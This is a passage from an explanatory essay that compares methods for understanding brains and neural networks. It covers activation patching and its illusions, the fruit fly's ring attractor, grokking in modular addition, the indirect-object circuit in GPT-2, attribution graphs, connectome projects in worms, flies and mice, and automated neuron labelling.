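output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = *x*

The network computes its output entirely through the third unit. The first unit carries *x* but does not affect the output, and the second can affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), from a source with *x* = 5 into a target with *x* = 1, must raise the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 1 to 5. Each of the two units therefore gains 2, and the state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the network had received the source input. The patch takes the information about *x* from the first unit and changes the output through the second. A search such as DAS could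 easily choose this direction, although it does not involve the one unit that the network normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues reported this illusion in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They did not reject patching along directions altogether, and gave a successful case in which they used earlier work on the circuit to decide where to look.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can count as illusions by Makelov's definition. They also argued that the illusions found in real models came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions.

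The example supports part of each side's case. The patched state (3, 2, 1) is unnatural, because natural states have *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₁ = *h*₃. But if the researcher patches only the third unit, which is the right place, the state becomes (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural, and the output is again 5. So an unnatural state isn't enough to discredit an explanation. A better test is to hold the second unit at its usual value of zero while patching. The output then falls back to 1 under the first patch but stays at 5 when the third unit is patched. This test requires knowing which unit to hold, and a large model has many units that are inactive on the researcher's inputs.

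### Checks and a remedy

A cheap first check is to measure how far a patched state lies from the natural ones. Ordinary distance is misleading when units vary together, so researchers can use the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*(**h**) = √((**h** − **μ**)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**))

where **μ** is the average natural state and **C** is the table of covariances. Suppose two units have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The states (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the units rarely move in opposite directions.

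This measure treats the natural states as a single oval cloud. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example, and the centre of that circle has a distance of zero even though it represents no day. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a state is natural.

Nadaf's software applies the check to patching in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. It classifies distant patches as harmless if they have a small effect and pernicious if they have a large one. This seems too simple, because a patch in the right place should have a large effect, and a patch that has a small effect in one context may have a large one in another.

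Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by skipping patching and measuring how much each component adds directly to the score. In Nadaf's tests on two reward models, the rank correlation between these direct contributions and the effects of patching averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Nadaf thinks redundant pathways are a plausible reason.

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to include naturalness in the training of DAS:

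total loss = DAS loss + ε × (distance between the patched state and a natural reference)

The reference is the average of natural states that have the values the patch should produce. In the addition example, these would be states from inputs where *a* + *b* = 9 and *c* = 3. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε made patched states more natural without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. On artificial data, training on this distance alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases.

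The more natural patches also worked better on new data. The researchers trained on one group of classes and tested on another group whose classes were spaced differently. Across 30 training runs, distance from natural activity accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new group. The runs used different losses, so some other effect of the new loss may explain part of this relationship.

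The remedy has limits, which the researchers partly acknowledge. A smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. The method also needs natural inputs with the intended combination of values. These were rare in the language model's data, so the researchers had to generate more. The reference is also an average, and their own class A example shows that the network may treat an average quite differently from the states that went into it.

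### What unnatural states can reveal

Unnatural states can still help us find out what a network can do. Jazayeri and Afraz argue that an off-manifold perturbation that selectively controls a behaviour can tell us more than a natural one, because it suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on the dimensions in which the pattern was unnatural. For example, stimulating the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes, so the activity is presumably not what ordinary images produce. Yet strong stimulation there makes animals move their eyes reflexively, which suggests that this response doesn't need the full natural pattern.

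Changing the timing of activity can be informative in the same way. Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled HVC in songbirds, slowing its activity to an abnormal pace. The song slowed down but kept its overall structure, which is strong evidence that HVC controls the song's speed.

Such results can be confusing, though, without some knowledge of how the network normally works. When researchers stimulated single light-sensitive cone cells in people's eyes, which never happens in everyday vision, the participants reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen. This was valuable because vision scientists already knew that colour vision depends on three types of cone. Jazayeri and Afraz suspect that researchers who had started with this experiment might have missed that principle.

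Researchers often put artificial networks into unnatural states deliberately. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. Safety researchers also steer models, partly to find behaviour that ordinary prompts don't bring out. A successful result shows that the weights can produce the behaviour, but not that any real input would cause it.

A pathway that is inactive on the researcher's inputs may still become active on others. In the disc example, the unit that needs *h*₁ + *h*₂ to exceed 1.5 could detect something missing from the test data. A researcher who discovers the unit by patching can search for a real input that activates it. If they find one, the disc left out some of the network's natural states. If they don't, the unit may be irrelevant, or the search may have missed the right input.

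## When does a set of parts count as a circuit that explains a behaviour?

Someone who has found every part that a behaviour depends on may still not know how the parts produce it. Suppose one network outputs the smaller of two inputs and another outputs their product. If both inputs are normally 1 and ablating an input sets it to 0, then ablating either or both makes each network output 0. But if both inputs fall to 0.5, the first network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.25. You can't predict this difference from a list of necessary parts, but you can from an account of what the parts compute and how they combine. Researchers in both fields use the word "circuit" for both the list and the account.

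### The fly's compass

One of neuroscience's best accounts of a circuit explains how a fruit fly tracks which way it is facing. The theory began with mammals, which have neurons that each fire fastest for one direction of the head and stay active in the dark. Decades before anyone found such a circuit in a fly, theorists proposed that these neurons form a ring, ordered by preferred direction. Each neuron excites its neighbours, and all of them inhibit one another. The excitation sustains a patch of activity, called a bump, without outside input, and the inhibition prevents a second bump. Because the ring is the same all the way round, the bump can stay at any position, and that position can store a heading. Theorists call this network a ring attractor.

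For example, suppose the neurons are numbered in order around the ring. Each active neuron gives 2 units of excitation to itself and 1 to each neighbour, and inhibition silences all but the three neurons that receive the most excitation. If neurons 3, 4 and 5 are active, neurons 2 to 6 receive 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1 units. Neurons 3, 4 and 5 receive the most, so they stay active and the bump stays where it is.

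To follow a turn, the ring needs two extra sets of neurons, one for each direction, that copy the bump and pass it one place along. If the clockwise set adds 3 units to the neuron after each active one, neurons 2 to 6 receive 1, 3, 7, 6 and 4. Neurons 4, 5 and 6 now receive the most input, so the bump moves one place. When the fly goes straight, both sets push equally and the bump stays still.

In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported a bump like this in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain. The bump moved around the ellipsoid body as a tethered fly turned, even in darkness. Kakaria and de Bivort's *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017) lists five signs of a ring attractor in those recordings: the bump responded to a landmark's position, persisted without a landmark, settled on one of two competing landmarks, occasionally switched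 between them, and slid or jumped when a landmark moved.

Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested the theory in 2017 by using light to create an artificial bump at a different place on the ring. The new bump replaced the existing one, and the circuit then maintained it with natural-looking dynamics. If these neurons only displayed a heading that the fly computed elsewhere, the bump should have returned to the old heading. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second population of neurons that carries the fly's turning speed and moves the bump, as the theory requires. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the fly's wiring also matches a ring attractor, but nobody has yet been able to make this comparison for the mammalian neurons.

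Simulations show that the circuit's wiring could work as a ring attractor, but they add only limited evidence that it does. The bump in *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* is 82.7° wide, compared with 82.3° in real flies, but the modellers chose the strength of excitation to match the measured width. In *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, an algorithm searched for connection strengths that would make the circuit a ring attractor.

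Models are more informative about the effects of differences in wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, found that the locust's circuit, like the fly's, can act as a ring attractor. But the fly's pattern of inhibition lets its circuit respond faster to turns, and extra connections make the locust's circuit more tolerant of noise. So calling both circuits ring attractors is correct, but it leaves out differences that probably matter to the animals.

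### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, give a similarly detailed account of an artificial network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right, but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it began to get nearly all of them right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

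The trained network adds by rotation. It first represents each number as a position on a circle:

*a* → (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113

If the frequency *k* is 1, each step is about 3.2° and 113 steps make a full turn, so the subtraction of 113 happens automatically. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two positions using these identities:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

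sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, the output weights score every possible answer *c*:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

For each *c*, cos *wc* and sin *wc* are fixed numbers, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

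Nanda and colleagues checked each step separately. The output weights consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted function of *a* + *b* explained 93–98% of the variance in activity along each direction. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with a fitted sum of five cosines also lowered its prediction error on new pairs, so what the explanation leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

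The explanation also helped show why performance on new pairs improved suddenly during training. The researchers measured performance with only these frequencies and then without them, and found that the circular mechanism had developed gradually before the sudden improvement. The improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with the mechanism.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that this use of Fourier transforms (which split a pattern into waves) is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn the same task by an algorithm that doesn't rely on these identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the identities in a quite different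 network, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Choosing between two names

Natural language is harder to study because nobody can write down all the inputs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one narrow language task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple method is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The researchers attributed this method to 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads.

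They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This copies a head's activity from a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to one chosen later component. Other heads still respond to the original activity, so the test separates direct influence from influence through intermediaries. In the order in which the model uses them, the main heads work as follows:

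1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal its position. Induction heads produce a similar signal by another route, with help from previous-token heads, which copy information about each word to the word after it.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") pick up this signal and steer the name movers' attention away from "John". They pass on both the name and its position, but the position has more effect.
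3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative name movers partly counteract them, perhaps to make the model's mistakes less costly.

Backup heads, which take over when the name movers are missing, make up the last of the seven groups.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads play these roles, as well as how important the heads are. For example, if a name mover attends only to one name, its weights should promote that name. The name movers' weights put the name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

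The researchers then proposed three tests of the whole circuit. Let *F* be the average difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect names, *M* the full model, and *C* the circuit, meaning the model with the activity of every head outside the circuit replaced by an average.

| Test | Quantity | What it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)\| | Small |
| Completeness | \|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)\| | Small for every set of heads *K* in the circuit |
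| Minimality | \|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)\| | Large for some *K*, for each head *v* |

The completeness test is meant to detect redundancy. If a network outputs max(*a*, *b*) and *a* and *b* are both 1, a circuit that contains only *a* is perfectly faithful. But removing *a* from both the circuit and the network makes the circuit output 0, while the network still outputs 1.

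The circuit's *F* differed from the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. It also seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. Every head passed the minimality test, though the effect of some heads was only about 1% of the original score.

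A smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It would have been the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion, but the completeness test exposed its omissions much more easily than the larger circuit's.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by ruling out whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" again instead gave 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have made this prediction without knowing the circuit. They also found the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't explain.

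The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names better than it explains why the model produces a name at all. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% on the task, presumably because the model sometimes ranks another word above the correct name. The account also omits the feed-forward layers, even though the model can't do the task when all of them after the first are knocked out.

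### What a faithfulness score measures

The 87% figure depends on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the test while keeping the circuit the same. The score fell when they replaced activity with values from another prompt instead of averages. It also fell when they replaced activity at every word, rather than only at the words where a head has no role in the circuit. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. The version of the test that best matches the claimed circuit cuts connections and takes word positions into account. Its median score was well above 100%, which means that the isolated circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

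The result also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing the circuit's score difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which hides how much the circuit's success varies. Miller and colleagues found percentages far below 0% and far above 100% on individual prompts, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

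Some of these choices change the question as well as the score. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled network that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the network, but giving it the value from another input changes nothing. The connection belongs to the circuit if keeping track of position is part of the behaviour to be explained. When the researchers used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods all found it perfectly. Earlier tests scored these methods against a circuit defined by setting values to zero, which made them look worse than they were.

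A well-known circuit can also be a poor test for newer methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows OpenAI's GPT-5 describing the indirect-object circuit, including the main groups of heads, although GPT-5 wrongly attributes the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be reproducing published descriptions of it.

### Attribution graphs

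Wang and colleagues needed a set of similar prompts and a lot of manual work to identify one circuit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method, which produces a diagram, called an attribution graph, of how a model reached its output on a single prompt.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's feed-forward layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, few of which are active at once. But it predicts the feed-forward layers' output instead of reconstructing their activity, and each feature can contribute to every later layer. On a test set of prompts that an 18-layer model completed correctly but not too confidently, the replacement model predicted the same next word as the original 50% of the time.

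That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their original values. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

input to feature *t* = Σ (activation of source *s* × weight from *s* to *t*)

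Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers then remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The error terms make the local version reproduce the model's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that it works in the same way. Suppose a layer computes *x*² and its replacement computes 2*x*. At *x* = 3 they give 9 and 6, and an error term of 3 makes them agree. If *x* then rises to 4 and the error term stays at 3, the layer gives 16 and the corrected replacement gives 11. Researchers therefore have to test the graph by changing activity in the original model.

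In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features in the real model weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, found on a similar prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not predict that answer.

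Other interventions fit the proposed circuit less well. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that the same model estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

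Tests on many features also only partly support the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the local version and the original model responded fairly similarly, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Some of the agreement is automatic, since the usual procedure fixes the activity of earlier layers at values derived from the replacement. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

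A more basic problem is that, with attention frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the model attends to "Sally" and repeats it. The graph traces the second "Sally" back to the first, but this misses the interesting part of the mechanism. Error terms can also hide the mechanism. In a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

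Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them insight they judged satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Replications and graph measures

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for open-weight models in May 2025. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* then compared the method's results with an existing explanation of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had earlier found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year. Goodfire's graph contained relevant features, but some of the most influential promoted large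 numbers almost regardless of the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues used many, so the difference may come from the selection or from the replacement model. Either way, features that explain the answer to one prompt can be a poor guide to the general rule the model follows.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop submission, proposes analysing attribution graphs with tools from network neuroscience, which describes the brain as a network of regions and measures properties such as which regions are hubs. It sets out eight translations of these ideas to transformers, each with criteria for failure. The criteria are a sensible precaution because researchers can calculate such measures for any graph, including a misleading one. A hub in an attribution graph may be important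 to the original model, or only to the replacement model. Even in the first case, the hub's position doesn't show what it computes.

### Why the strong cases worked

The explanations of the fly's compass and of modular addition both concern very narrow behaviours. A heading is a single angle, and Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every possible input. Both explanations also make exact predictions. The ring-attractor theory existed long before the fly experiments, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the bump. Nanda and colleagues found their algorithm by studying the network, but it was precise enough to predict which frequencies the network could do without. Both explanations then survived interventions that could have refuted them.

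The indirect-object circuit and the Dallas graph have some of these strengths. Each is based on a simple algorithm that a person could suggest in advance, and each led to correct predictions about how the model would respond to a new sentence or a substituted state. But neither account includes a prediction of how large an effect should be, so a wide range of results would count as a success.

For broader behaviours, researchers don't even have a complete set of inputs on which to check an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues had one for addition, where they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when they relied only on examples of text. For instance, they had thought one feature meant that the sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse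 mistakes with the many similar features involved in refusing a request, for which nobody can draw such a plot.

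## Is a complete map of a network enough to understand it?

Researchers can't check an explanation of a large network on every possible input, but they can try to list all the network's parts and connections. Several large neuroscience projects have attempted this, partly in the hope that explanations would follow. Neuroscience's methods failed on the game chip even though its complete wiring diagram was available, but most of those methods didn't use the diagram.

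### The worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. This took a decade of tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images, according to the review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026). *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that the diagram still had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord.

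Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder explained in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) why the diagram hadn't revealed how the worm works. A wiring diagram leaves out neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how strongly neurons respond and how strongly they affect one another. Marder studies a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have long known how these neurons are wired, but that one diagram contains many possible circuits. The neurons produce different rhythms under different neuromodulators, and some switch from one rhythm to another.

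A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose it makes ten synapses onto itself, so that

activity at the next step = 10 × *g* × activity now

where *g* is the effect of one synapse. If *g* is 0.05, activity halves at every step and falls to 3% of its starting value after five steps. If *g* is 0.1, activity stays where it is indefinitely. The first neuron forgets its input and the second remembers it, but their wiring diagrams are identical. A neuromodulator that doubled *g* would turn one into the other.

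Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread between neurons. They stimulated one neuron at a time with light in 113 immobilised worms and recorded the responses of other neurons. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

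Synapse counts alone don't predict these responses because a signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took connection strengths from the wiring diagram and estimated signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more. But across all pairs the model's *R*² was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements helped, but the model still matched them poorly.

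Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. RID releases neuropeptides, small proteins that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. In mutant worms that can't release them normally, three of the strongest responses weakened or disappeared. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

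The genetically modified worms moved at less than a quarter of the normal speed, so their signalling may also have differed from ordinary worms'. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could also explain some of the mismatch. But those assumptions can't explain why many pairs of neurons joined directly by a synapse showed no response, because that comparison doesn't use the simulation.

### The fly

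*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes FlyWire, a map of the brain of one female fruit fly. The map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons in microscope images, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

The map isn't fully complete. More than half of the roughly 130 million synapses the software detected don't yet link two identified neurons, mostly because fine twigs haven't been attached to their neurons. The map also omits gap junctions and relies on predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases.

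Even so, simple models built on the map have made surprisingly good predictions. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons. They took all but one of the model's parameters from the map and earlier work, and the remaining one set the strength per synapse. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) always fired. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

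They then tested the model on 106 types of cell, activating each type with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It missed four others that also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no extension" every time would have been right about 92. The positive predictions are better evidence for the model, because 10 of the 11 were right when only 13% of the types tested caused extension.

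All the model's neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting an inhibitory neuron changes nothing. In a real brain, this can allow other cells to fire, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that this difference is why the model missed a cell type called Phantom. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type that appears to depend on neuropeptides, as RID does in the worm.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used the circuit's function as well as its wiring to model 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the pathways that detect motion. The wiring was fixed, but the neurons' resting levels, response speeds and synapse strengths were unknown. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the model to detect motion in videos,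 without using any recordings of neurons.

They trained 50 versions and examined the ten that did best. The median prediction of these ten was correct about whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light increasing or decreasing. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the models still got most of the responses to light and dark right, but did poorly on the direction of motion. Even after training, models given only which cell types connect to which made poor predictions.

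This approach requires the researcher to know what the circuit is for. Neuroscientists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, but for much of the brain nobody could say what task to train a model on.

Recordings could fill this gap. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) used simulated pairs of networks to study how many neurons would need to be recorded. A "student" network had the same connection strengths as a "teacher" but lacked information about the properties of the teacher's neurons. With only the wiring to go on, the student often behaved quite differently from the teacher. But when they trained the student to match the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could often predict the activity of the rest. The number of neurons they needed to record depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the network's size. This is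 encouraging for large brains, but the student started with every connection the teacher had. A model of the worm built from its wiring diagram would lack RID's chemical signals.

### Mapping the mouse

MICrONS, a research programme that cost the US government about $100 million, recorded neural activity and mapped wiring in the same mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports recordings from about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, and a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Matching the two datasets is slow, and *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons with both kinds of data.

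*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* combines a wiring map with recordings of neural activity. It reports that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even when they are in different visual areas. This rule helps explain how the cortex is organised, but many different computations could be consistent with it. A whole mouse brain would be far harder to map. Kyllmann and Keesey cite an estimate that the data would take up an exabyte, about as much as a million laptops can store.

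The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that agreed to study the same decision task, mapped brain activity but not wiring. In *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) planned to record from across the brains of mice performing the task. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* reports that the project eventually covered 139 mice, 12 laboratories and 279 brain areas.

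In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) found activity related to the mouse's coming movement almost everywhere they looked. Signals about the visual stimulus were less widespread and appeared first in the classical visual areas. Recording from only a few favoured areas could easily have made those areas look special. But the map doesn't show which of these areas the decision depends on.

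The same group also tested whether its measurements were reproducible. Ten laboratories repeatedly aimed probes at the same place in the mouse brain, producing 121 replicates. Some results still varied a great deal, although every laboratory used the same task and equipment. This was partly because the probes didn't always end up in the intended place, and because common tests of whether a single neuron responds to some aspect of the task had too little statistical power. Quality checks made the results more consistent, but *Open Data In Neurophysiology* (2025) points out that different analyses of the same recordings can still lead to different conclusions.

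### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, is the best-known attempt to understand a brain by assembling everything known about it. Its leader, Henry Markram, hoped to simulate an entire human brain within about ten years. The European Union chose the project for a programme with planned funding of about a billion euros over the decade.

In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project, and more than 800 people eventually signed it. They considered the project's approach too narrow and its management opaque, and objected to a plan to drop cognitive neuroscience from its core. Many critics also thought it was too early to try to simulate a human brain. A mediation committee largely agreed with the complaints, and the project replaced its leadership structure and turned towards shared data, brain atlases and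 computing tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain. It left a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online research platform.

The outcome doesn't show that simulating whole brains is a mistake, since Shiu and colleagues' model covers nearly a whole fly brain. But they had the wiring, which nobody has for a human brain, and they asked questions that an experiment could answer within weeks. *In Silico* (2021) warns that a simulation may offer little insight unless both its neurons and its connections are realistic. The Human Brain Project would have needed realistic models of some 86 billion neurons and their connections.

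### When the wiring comes free

Interpretability researchers already have a network's wiring and activity, which biologists have to measure. Artificial networks also have no equivalent of RID's peptides, which carry signals outside the wiring. But researchers still don't know what the parts of a network do, so the maps they make are descriptions of what those parts seem to do.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

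1. GPT-4 reads a few passages that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 gets only this description and estimates the neuron's activation at each token of new passages. Some of these passages activate the neuron strongly and others come from random text.
3. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

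A correlation of 0.7 means that the description accounts for about half the variance. The project counted a neuron as interpretable if its description scored above 0.7, and 1.7% of neurons met that threshold.

Even a description with a high score can omit something important. Suppose a neuron is active on 22 of 1,000 tokens, always at the same strength. Twenty of those tokens are in text about cooking, and the other two are in text about poisons. A description that mentions only cooking predicts 998 of the 1,000 tokens correctly and scores 0.95. If the test passages don't mention poisons, it scores a perfect 1. Either way, an auditor who searched the descriptions for "poison" would miss this neuron.

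The score also measures only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions by intervening on the neurons, and found that even the most confident descriptions had little or no causal efficacy. Error rates were also high when they checked which inputs activated the neurons. Even accurate descriptions would not show how the neurons work together.

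Feature catalogues have grown quickly despite these problems. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a large sample of text. The researchers suspected that even this set of features was far from complete, and that finding every feature with their methods might take more computation than training the model had.

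Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it, roughly a ninth of the estimate for a mouse connectome. The release is too large to understand without a summary. It has over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the five models it describes, although much of this is duplication because it offers several dictionaries of different sizes for the same layers.

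Others have gone back to labelling neurons. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce published automatic descriptions of every feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Cammarata expects understanding to compound as such a map fills in. That could happen if labelling one neuron makes it easier to work out what its neighbours do, but a wrong label would then lead to errors about the neighbours too.

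### What has made maps useful

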